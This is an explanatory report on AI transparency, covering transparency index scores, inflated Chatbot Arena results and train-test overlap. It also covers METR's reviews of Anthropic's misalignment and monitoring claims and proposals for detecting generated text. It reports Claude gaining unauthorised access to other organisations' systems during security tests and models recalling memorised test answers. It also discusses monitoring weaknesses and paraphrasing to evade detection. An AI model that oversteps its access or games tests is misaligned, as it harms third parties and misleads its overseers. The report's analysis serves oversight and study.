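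Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to file a report, down from 74% in 2024. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Far more people use their models than use IBM's or Writer's. The public has therefore probably lost information about the models it uses, even though the 17-point fall in the average score is much weaker evidence of declining transparency than it seems.

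The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Citations dated 2026 refer to the same paper, which Wan and colleagues republished in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The models in this edition were the companies' flagships in May 2025 and are now well out of date. Wan and colleagues expected scores on training data to improve in the next edition because of the EU's training-content summaries, and they matched their data questions to the EU's template. OpenAI earned only one of the 12 data-acquisition points for o3. Its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, which names several of the models that generated its synthetic data, would probably score somewhat higher.

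### What a point is worth

The index weights every indicator equally, so a company earns as much for publishing terms of use, which its lawyers would require anyway, as for listing the licensed sources of its training data. All 13 companies earned the point for terms of use and three more points for publishing a change log, stating who may use the model, and stating what it may be used for. Midjourney and xAI each scored 14 points, including these four.

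Equal weighting can also give similar totals to companies that disclose different things. OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32, yet they received the same result on only 53 of the 100 indicators. DeepSeek earned three of the four points for basic information about its model and four of the nine for computing power, while OpenAI earned none in either category. OpenAI earned five of the seven points for monitoring its model after release, and DeepSeek earned none. The totals are therefore of little use to a scientist studying how models are built, who would rank DeepSeek higher, or to an official worried about misuse, who would rank OpenAI higher.

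EleutherAI objected to the weighting soon after the first edition appeared. Its critique came from people who had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the ten models scored, or who belonged to institutions that had, so they had an interest in the outcome. They argued that researchers care most about access to the weights and the training data, which together were worth only three points in 100. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model. They also wrote that many of the other questions suited a company selling a service but made no sense for a free research model whose makers do not and should not track its users.

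The complaint about research models is somewhat weaker now, because the 2025 edition covers only companies, but the complaint about weights and data still applies. Open weights directly earn one point, as does giving a third party access to the data. Any other way of distributing the points would also favour some purposes over others. If weights and data counted for half the total, a company could score well while disclosing nothing about accidents or misuse. Readers can avoid this problem by looking at the results for each subject separately, which the researchers publish.

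The way the index scores missing information is a more serious problem. In 2025 the researchers began giving points to developers that admit they lack a fact and name who has it. This is fair to small companies and lets regulators know whom to ask, but developers can now earn a point without the public learning the fact.

IBM, for example, earned four of the five points for usage data, three of them for stating that it has no such data. One reason it has none is that its own terms prevent it from looking at how customers use watsonx.ai, a platform it owns and operates. Those terms are a respectable way to protect customers' privacy, but they leave outsiders knowing nothing about how much people use the model or for what. Anthropic, which had published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude, earned three points.

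Wan and colleagues name IBM as one of three companies that disclose evaluations of how well their safeguards work. But according to the report Stanford CRFM published, IBM answered that it does not measure risk before adding safeguards because the unfinished model is unsuitable for the tests. The scorers accepted this explanation as sufficient. IBM gave the same answer to the next question, about whether outsiders could reproduce the evaluation, and received no point. Counting "we don't know" and "we don't do this" separately would make the scores much easier to interpret.

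The seven companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, averaging 54, while the six that did not averaged 25. Some of this gap would exist anyway, since secretive companies are less likely to fill in a questionnaire. To estimate how much, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as the weights or the terms of use, where a report should make little difference. Companies that filed reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. The reporting companies were more open, but the difference was proportionally much smaller than in the overall scores, so much of the overall gap probably comes from reporting itself.

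EleutherAI had called the index "mostly pay-to-win" and warned that large companies would hire people to produce documents for each item on the checklist, while small ones fell behind. The warning about large companies looks right, since IBM's answers follow the format of the researchers' sample answers almost throughout. But small companies have not fallen behind so far. Two of the three highest scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, are start-ups, and far richer companies declined to take part or scored below 50.

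Answers written to satisfy a checklist can still be useful if they contain usable numbers. IBM reported that it trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens, using 5.66 × 10²³ operations. A common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives 5.76 × 10²³, so the three figures are consistent. Other figures fit less well. IBM reported 768 chips, 120 days of training and 832,102 chip-hours, but 768 chips running continuously would reach that total in about 45 days. Pauses or long stretches on fewer chips could explain the difference, but IBM did not mention any.

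The researchers awarded all of these points without commenting on the mismatch. This is consistent with their method, because they assess whether a company has disclosed something clearly and cannot inspect its computers. Several of IBM's answers, including those on energy and risk, also describe Granite 3.0, although the index lists Granite 3.3 as the model it scored. Wan and colleagues disclose that Stanford's AI institute and the centre that runs the index have partnerships with IBM and Google, and state that these did not affect the scoring. Stanford publishes every company's answers with the reason for each score, so readers can check the individual decisions.

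## Test results that outsiders cannot check

A company gets credit on the index for publishing a test result clearly, whether or not the result is right. To check the result, an outsider would need the model the company tested, a record of how many attempts the company made, and enough of the training data to know whether it included the test questions. Outsiders rarely have all of this. When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders have none of it and depend on what the company tells them or on the few reviewers it lets in.

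### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website, started in 2023, that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calls each such contest a battle, and it converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method that statisticians also use to rate players in sports and games. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores, S_A and S_B:

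P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their battles, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%. Because new questions arrive every day, a model can't do well just by memorising a fixed set of answers. Journalists and the industry soon gave the ranking great weight.

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. But the score belonged to a different version, which Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta labelled that version experimental and mentioned the tuning only in small print. Users noticed the mismatch within days, because they could run the released model and compare its answers with those in the Arena. LMArena, which runs the ranking, responded that Meta should have made the difference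 clearer, and changed its rules. It also added the downloadable version, which came 32nd. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit".

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published at the end of April 2025, audited LMArena's ranking using two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the Arena, and the team began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles. They found that LMArena let some developers enter several unnamed versions of a model at the same time, see each one's score, and publish only the result they liked. In battles they collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from any university. Meta had another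 16 in the Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images.

Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions each have a true score of 1,400, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points because only a limited number of people voted. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single score has a 16% chance of being more than 10 points too high. The chance that all 27 scores avoid this is 0.84²⁷, or about 1%, so the best one almost certainly overstates the true score by at least 10 points. On average, the largest of 27 such errors is 2.0 standard deviations above zero, so the published score would be about 1,420. Most of the inflation comes from the first few attempts. It is about 6 points for the best of two versions, 15 for the best of ten, 20 for the best of 27 and 22 for the best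 of 50.

An error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Users would prefer a model with a 20-point lead in only 53 of 100 comparisons, but that lead can move it up several places when many models have similar scores.

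Meta's gain is harder to estimate because LMArena did not publish the scores of the 27 versions. Singh and colleagues had to rely on a simulation in which the versions differ in quality as well as luck. They report its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Some of that gain would be real, since a developer that tries several different models and releases the best one gives its users a better model.

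LMArena disputed much of the paper. It replied that its policy on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that large companies entered more versions because they made more models. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points for the best of 50 versions, and argued that even this would fade as new people voted on the published model. The lower estimate is plausible for models with many votes, because by the arithmetic above it implies an error of about 5 points instead of 10, and four times as many votes would halve the error.

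New votes do correct for luck, but only if they are cast on the model people can use. Luck also can't explain a gap of thirty places between two versions of Maverick. Meta had made one of them unusually good at winning votes, which is different from making it useful. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of privately run evaluations, similarly warns that a model can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

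Developers can tune their models this way more easily if they have seen many of the voters' questions. A company that hosts its own model receives every question the Arena sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. The shares are uneven partly because LMArena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, but the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

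To test how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. As the share increased from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks hardly improved. LMArena objected that an AI model judges the answers in ArenaHard, so the experiment did not measure human voters' preferences. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models does not guarantee that a model trained specifically on this data would gain as much with people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the data helps, but the size of the benefit is only weakly supported.

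Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to about three versions at a time. They also ask it to sample models more fairly, remove open and proprietary models at equal rates, and list the ones it removes. By their count, it had quietly retired 205 of 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. LMArena refused to publish scores for models that nobody else can try. Their unavailability is a reasonable argument against ranking them, but LMArena could still publish how many versions each developer tested so that readers could allow for inflated scores.

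Developers who run a benchmark in-house can also try several prompts, settings and stages of training and publish the best score. They leave no public record of battles to audit. Their scores would be much easier to interpret if they also published the number of attempts.

### Questions the model has already seen

In the same week as the Arena dispute, Meta denied rumours that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. The denial may well have been true, but Meta had not published the training data, so nobody outside the company could confirm it.

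Suppose 20 of a test's 100 questions were in a model's training data. The model recalls those 20 answers and gets 48 of the other 80 questions right, or 60%. Its published score is 68%. A competitor that had seen none of the questions and answered 65% correctly would rank lower, despite being better at unfamiliar questions.

Suppose a model answers 68 of 100 test questions correctly but had already seen 20 of the questions in training. If the developer identifies those 20, anyone can remove them and calculate the score on the rest, which is 48/80. If the developer discloses only that the overlap is 20%, readers can work out that the model's real success rate is between 60%, if it recalled every familiar answer, and 68%, if familiarity made no difference. Without any disclosure, they can't rule out that the model had seen all 68 questions it got right and solved none itself.

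*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways in which training data and test data come to overlap. Researchers post their tests on public websites, where crawlers collect them. Many tests use material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. When someone tests a model through a developer's online service, the developer receives the questions and may keep them to train its next model.

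Memorised answers can greatly inflate a model's test results. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces, but none of the more recent ones that people tried. Ten problems is a small sample, but the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 recalled the older solutions from its training data. The research group Transluce found that Claude 3.5 gave memorised answers to some hacking exercises that were broken and therefore impossible to solve.

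Developers usually measure the overlap between test questions and training data by searching the training data for short runs of words or characters from the questions. The result depends on the length of the runs, whether near matches count, and how many matches it takes to mark a question as seen. OpenAI matched characters for GPT-4, while others match tokens, so the figures are hard to compare between companies.

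Text matching misses translations, summaries and paraphrases, which can give away an answer just as well as the original. It also flags harmless text. When Zhang and colleagues compared several tests with the Pile, the matches included the alphabet and a stock opening line of programming exercises, but also actual questions from two well-known tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Researchers without the training data have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on the test questions. They can give it the beginning of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also check whether it assigns suspiciously high probabilities to unusual words in the test, or a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in other orders. These methods often work only if a question appeared many times in the training data, and a developer can defeat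 them by training the model not to repeat that data.

Test makers have some defences against models being trained on their questions. They can keep the questions secret, but outsiders must then trust that the test is sound. They can write new questions, but these stay new only until the next round of training. Some add a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it, but copies of the questions often circulate without it.

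An account from the developer, who has the data, is better than any of this. Zhang and colleagues looked for such accounts in the documents for 30 developers' main models, as of September 2024, and found enough information for nine. Four of the nine had open training data, so anyone could measure the overlap with test questions. The other five, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple, had published their own analysis or described how they filtered test questions out. Three of the nine qualified only after the researchers contacted them. Of the remaining 21, Google gave too little detail about its method and the rest had published no analysis. The standard was low, because Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of a developer's method.

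An effort to get developers to use one standard procedure, with the same tests and software, drew interest from Writer, Meta and Cohere but stalled because companies had little to gain from it. A developer that reports a high overlap between its training data and the tests makes its own scores look worse, while competitors that report nothing avoid this.

Zhang and colleagues credited OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer for their disclosures about overlap between training and test data. A year later, Wan and colleagues judged the disclosures of 13 companies, including these four, inadequate. The two studies used different criteria and covered different models, so this doesn't prove that the four became more secretive. But readers of the main capability results in 2025 had no good way to account for models recalling test material from their training data.

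Independent evaluators face the same difficulty. The evaluation group METR built one of its benchmarks from a task collection called HCAST. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, a criticism it could make because METR had disclosed the figure. But METR can't find out which of those solutions a particular developer trained on unless the developer tells it.

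### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Tests of dangerous behaviour raise a further problem, because a developer may have good reasons to withhold the results. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company calls only Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. It argued that the models were unlikely to be able to do much in secret, that its tests indicated that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm.

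Three members of METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked from Anthropic's internal version, which contains passages that the public version leaves out. They had no other evidence and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Its comments led to some minor changes but did not change the conclusions.

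The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because models aren't yet capable enough, that reassurance won't last as they improve, and safety will depend more on the safeguards.

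The reviewers also concluded, from examples that appeared only in the internal version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, explains that Anthropic left some weaknesses out of the public version to keep them out of search engines and the data that trains future models. That reason is legitimate, but such a policy removes examples of weakness while examples of success can usually stay. Readers of the public version therefore get a more favourable impression of the safeguards, even if every sentence in it is true.

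The effect is like publishing only the best of 27 scores, except that somebody outside the company had seen the rest. Jurkovic and colleagues could tell the public whether the omissions made the monitoring look better or worse without revealing what was left out. Readers can now treat the public account as too optimistic, although they can't tell by how much.

Anthropic also removed one incident entirely. It had asked its own model, Claude, to critique the risk assessment, and Claude rated this incident among the most informative about the models' alignment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Claude is not an independent reviewer, but readers did learn from this part of its critique that something important was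 missing.

### How fast AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR had much better access for a second project, in which it studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and could question Anthropic's researchers. The staff did not ask to use the unreleased models.

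The public saw less of the evidence this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. The report included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Publishing the redacted material would not have settled everything, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

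One difference between the public and private versions of the August report is known. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97, or how uncertain Anthropic was.

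Anthropic sets an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, which it had revised since its previous report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR could dispute Anthropic's conclusion about the threshold because it had seen some of the measurements. When a company defines a threshold, measures its own models against it and publishes only the conclusion, outsiders have no evidence for challenging that conclusion.

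### What outside reviewers can and cannot replace

Reviewers can judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, and sometimes they get the company to change its account. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) then published its original review together with an updated one, which reflected changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version of the report. Readers could compare the two reviews.

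Preparing for a review can also expose things that a company has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting material for METR, the company's staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident without METR's involvement. But a small outside team could hardly have searched 481 million transcripts alone, so it would have to rely on the company's tools and ideas about where to look.

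A review is no substitute for published evidence. When LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagreed about the size of the inflation, other people could check the arithmetic and decide whom to believe, but if METR misreads a redacted chart, nobody outside Anthropic can correct the mistake. A second team with the same access would help, because readers could compare two independent judgements even without seeing the evidence.

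Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to stand in for the public. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave.

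METR twice found Anthropic's arguments inadequate in its reviews, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it goes easy on the company. The point about authority is harder to answer. Kanehiro Akinai's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that on 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic also said it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, as it had over the October review. The arrangement does not give METR a legal right to stay, and Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the assessment that METR published in November.

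Dependence on the company matters most for models that it never releases. Thousands of people could download Maverick and notice that it behaved differently from the version in the Arena, but nobody outside Anthropic can do that with Model 2 unless the company allows it. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to The Next Web, and had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did voluntarily give METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Some governments now test models before release too, but an internal model may have no release date to trigger a test.

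Delays also limit outside review. Anthropic's August report describes its models as they stood on 15 July 2026. METR's review of the misalignment section appeared 97 days later, and its review of the section on automated research 113 days later. Anyone can run new tests on a model that is on sale during such a delay, but the public has to wait for information about an internal model, which the company can already use to help build the next one.

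## Proposals from international expert groups: the Global Partnership on AI and the Partnership on AI

Most outside experts have far less access to developers than METR does, but they can still work out what developers should disclose and try to get governments or companies to adopt their proposals. Two groups with similar names have tried this. The Global Partnership on AI is a body of governments that recruits experts to carry out projects. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include some of the developers.

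### The Global Partnership and its merger with the OECD

Fourteen countries and the EU launched the Global Partnership in June 2020. It was the first intergovernmental institution with a permanent focus on AI, and its founding members had a combined population of 2.5 billion, according to the OECD's page on the *Responsible AI Working Group*. More than half of those people lived in India, and China was not a member.

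Member governments agreed a work plan at a yearly summit. Experts from universities, companies and civil society carried out the projects in four working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Support centres in Montreal and Paris supplied staff, and a third opened in Tokyo in 2024. The responsible AI group worked on pandemic modelling, checklists for using AI to cut carbon emissions, and a pilot project on political hate speech in India. It also worked with the data governance group on algorithmic transparency, but that project covered the algorithms governments use rather than the models companies sell.

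In July 2024 the members of the Global Partnership on AI agreed to form an "integrated partnership" with the OECD. The merger brought in the OECD countries that had not yet joined, for a total of 44 members, and kept non-OECD members such as India. The Global Partnership's projects became OECD projects, and member countries now approve its work plan through the OECD. The experts gained a larger organisation to publish and promote their work, but they probably lost some freedom, since governments that approve a document can weaken it.

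### The SAFE project

The Global Partnership's main project on foundation models was Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE). It grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process, in which the seven governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In October 2023 the G7 leaders called for practical projects with the Global Partnership, and that December its members added SAFE to their 2024 work plan. The Tokyo centre made SAFE its core mission. Its *SAFE Project* describes a plan for experts to map existing efforts to make AI safe, assess which of them worked, and present solutions to member countries.

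The centre invited about 400 experts to apply and selected 18. They held their first full meeting in October 2024, met seven more times in smaller groups, and finished at the end of the year. The work had two components. Cyrus Hodes led "Mapping AGI Safety Solutions", which produced a public database matching the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) with possible countermeasures. Inma Martinez led the component on technical trustworthiness and data governance, which is more relevant to what developers disclose.

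The results of Martinez's component appear in a report by Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025), *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models*. They argue that auditors need to examine the quality, accuracy and "lineage" of a model's training data. Lineage is the record of where data came from and what people did to it. They write that companies have run short of good data and cut corners to get more, sometimes without realising that the material was poor. They add that using data can be irresponsible even when it is legal. These worries are reasonable, but the report gives no example of a company or dataset to support them.

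Cortés and colleagues note that developers choose their own methods for validating their models, and that nobody certifies those methods. Some government AI institutes also run tests, but they keep the details secret so that developers can't prepare for them. Outsiders therefore can't properly check either set of results. The institutes also depend on developers' goodwill for access, and Cortés and colleagues fear that companies will eventually cooperate only where the law requires it.

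Their best example comes from two joint evaluations by the American and British institutes. The institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They tested OpenAI's o1 in only the first three, without explaining why they left out safeguards. OpenAI may have refused, the institutes may have run out of time, or they may have thought the test unnecessary. Readers of the published evaluation can't tell which, although these explanations would lead to very different views of OpenAI.

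Cortés and colleagues also warn that developers may not give policymakers full or timely information about some problems with their models. But they are surprisingly generous about what developers already publish, crediting OpenAI with research papers that explain its models' architectures and training, even though the GPT-4 report had withheld both two years earlier.

### What the SAFE experts recommended

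The most concrete of the report's eight recommendations is to keep incident records for each AI system. Existing databases collect news and user reports of harm from many different AI products, which makes it hard to learn how often a particular system fails or why. Cortés and colleagues want records like those engineers keep for aircraft and power stations, including the failure rate and the mean time between failures (2,500 hours for a system that fails four times in 10,000 hours of running). The records should also show whether the fault lay with a person, the data, the model or other software, or the computers. Developers could build on the status pages where they already announce outages. Outages are easy to count, but a model that gives a wrong answer keeps running, so somebody would first have to define what counts as a failure.

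The experts recommend that the international network of government institutes share knowledge, coordinate evaluations and respond to incidents together, so that it can survive a change of policy in any one country. They also recommend that the institutes' work on safety cover fairness and human rights, with measures of risk that count harm to individuals as well as to society. Another recommendation calls for standards that would make AI reliable enough to serve as infrastructure, but does not specify any.

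The experts go much further on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, urging governments to monitor the technology closely and "challenge companies to stop their developments". Governments did not stop the companies, which now sell agents as ordinary products. The remaining three recommendations from Cortés and colleagues, which have little to do with disclosure, are to protect human creativity as a human right, enforce stricter rules on social media, and treat AI safety as a foundation of future society.

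None of the eight would require a developer to disclose its training data or test results. Even the chapter on data governance is mostly about reporting incidents. An addendum from September 2025 comes closer, proposing to track data lineage in a way that companies can adopt and auditors can monitor. But it does not specify what the record should contain, who would appoint the auditors or what they could publish.

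The report does not state any government's policy. It did not go to the members of the Global Partnership or the OECD for approval, because the experts had planned it before the merger, and it carries a note that it should not be taken to reflect their positions. The OECD's notice of publication (2025) adds that the opinions are solely the authors'. Approval would have given the recommendations more weight, but the members could hardly have approved this text. The United States, for example, is a founding member, and Cortés and colleagues predict that its new administration may condone "unethical and unsafe approaches" to AI for the sake of competition.

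In the addendum, the experts asked to continue SAFE as a research activity outside the formal list of projects. The Tokyo centre planned a different project on generative AI for 2025, under a work plan that member countries had approved. An earlier and much narrower proposal shows the experts' influence on disclosure more clearly.

### A detector for every generator

In 2023 Alistair Knott and other members of the Global Partnership's social media project proposed that developers should have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting a generative model's output, and give everyone a tool for doing so, as a condition of releasing the model to the public. A teacher or newspaper editor could then submit a passage or picture and learn whether that model had produced it.

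A detection tool doesn't show how a developer made a model, but outsiders can test it, unlike most of the disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Anyone with access to the model can generate a hundred passages, submit them to the tool along with a hundred written by people, and count its mistakes.

Detectors that rely only on a text's style work badly. One that OpenAI released in January 2023 recognised only 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it six months later. Knott and colleagues argued that detection becomes realistic if the developer builds support for it into the generator. Cortés and colleagues, who include Knott, describe two ways to do this.

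One is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of likely candidates. In a simple scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, again at each step, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens.

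If half the vocabulary is green at each step, someone who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token passage, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A passage with 140 green tokens is more than five standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million passages. But in a 20-token passage, the same share of green tokens (14) would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the detector provides little evidence about a short comment on social media.

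In the other method, the developer keeps a private log of everything the model generates, and the detector searches it for a close match. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues proposed this in 2023 and tested it on passages they had paraphrased with another model to escape detection. With 15 million passages in the log, the search caught between 80% and 97% of the paraphrases and wrongly flagged 1% of human text. Paraphrasing damages a watermark because it replaces the tokens that carry the pattern, but it usually preserves the meaning, which the log search compares. A developer could use both methods.

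Each method has drawbacks. To keep a log, the developer must store users' conversations, including ones they thought they had deleted. The developer can store numerical fingerprints instead of the text, but a fingerprint that still matches after paraphrasing must contain some information about what the user was writing about.

False alarms also add up when many models each have their own detector. Suppose 50 developers each offer a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing, and their errors are independent. An essay a student wrote without AI would have about a 40% chance of being flagged by at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Preventing this would require either error rates far below 1% or a single service that queries all the detectors and accounts for their combined false alarms.

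The hardest cases are models with published weights. The developer can't log what a model generates on someone else's computer, and the user can often turn the watermark off. Users of the first Stable Diffusion image model could remove its watermark by deleting a line of code. A strict condition of release might therefore block open models while permitting closed ones, although open weights let outsiders study a model much more thoroughly. Someone who wants to deceive people could also choose a model from a developer that ignores the rule. The proposal would work best for the many ordinary users who don't try to hide what they are doing, which would still be useful to a school or a search engine.

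American senators discussed the proposal at a 2023 hearing where two of its authors, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified. It had more effect in Europe, where, according to Cortés and colleagues, discussions with the European Parliament and Commission led to additions to the AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or ...". The version adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for this duty, though the Commission later proposed more time for systems already on sale.

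The article is weaker than the original proposal. It does not require developers to prove that detection works before release, it does not itself oblige them to give the public a detector, and it calls for reliable marking only as far as is technically feasible. The claim of influence comes partly from Knott himself, and others were pressing for watermarks at the time. Seven American companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to develop them. Still, the timing and wording make it likely that the experts contributed. They had offered legislators one specific duty, with a technical argument that companies could fulfil it, while the legislators were writing the rules.

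Knott and colleagues have since considered who should have to use detectors once they exist. Some organisations will want to use them anyway; a developer, for instance, might use them to keep AI-generated text out of its training data. Others have less reason to check, and Cortés and colleagues suggest that new rules may have to cover them.

### Eight frameworks compared

The Partnership on AI, which has no member governments, tries to get its members to agree on good practice. In 2024 it examined whether governments were making compatible requests of developers. In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, Howell and Ifayemi compared the documents that eight policy frameworks required or recommended.

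| Framework | Force in 2024 | What developers would document |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Technical details, information for downstream developers, a public summary of training data, serious incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Partly binding | Reports to the Commerce Department on the most powerful models, including red-teaming results |
| US risk management framework (NIST) | Voluntary | Risks, tests, data policies and environmental effects |
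| G7 Hiroshima code | Voluntary | Technical details, datasets, instructions for use, "transparency reports" |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary | Capabilities, limits, suitable uses and risk assessments |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Binding on states that ratify it | Risks and safeguards, under national laws |
| OECD AI Principles | Voluntary | "Meaningful information", including on sources of data |
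| UK white paper | Voluntary | Key decisions during a system's life |

Howell and Ifayemi found no serious conflicts, mainly because most of the frameworks were too vague to conflict. Under the Hiroshima code, for example, a transparency report should contain "meaningful information", but the code does not define the term. They expected conflicts to appear later, as officials in different places filled in the details separately.

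The Hiroshima code and the EU's rules already differed on training data. Suppose a Canadian developer trains a model on web pages, licensed newspapers and its users' conversations. To follow the Hiroshima code, it has to document these datasets, but it can keep the document private. If it also sells the model in the EU, it has to publish a summary of the data. The developer can easily meet both requirements, and one internal record could serve for both, so the difference matters more to outsiders. A newspaper can learn something from the EU summary but nothing from the private document. A researcher who compares this developer with one that follows only the code will have a public document only for the first.

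The frameworks also applied to different models. The EU presumed that a model posed "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while the American order set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have faced the EU's stricter duties but fallen below the American threshold. Howell and Ifayemi wanted governments to agree on thresholds early, because standard forms are of limited use if each government applies them to different models.

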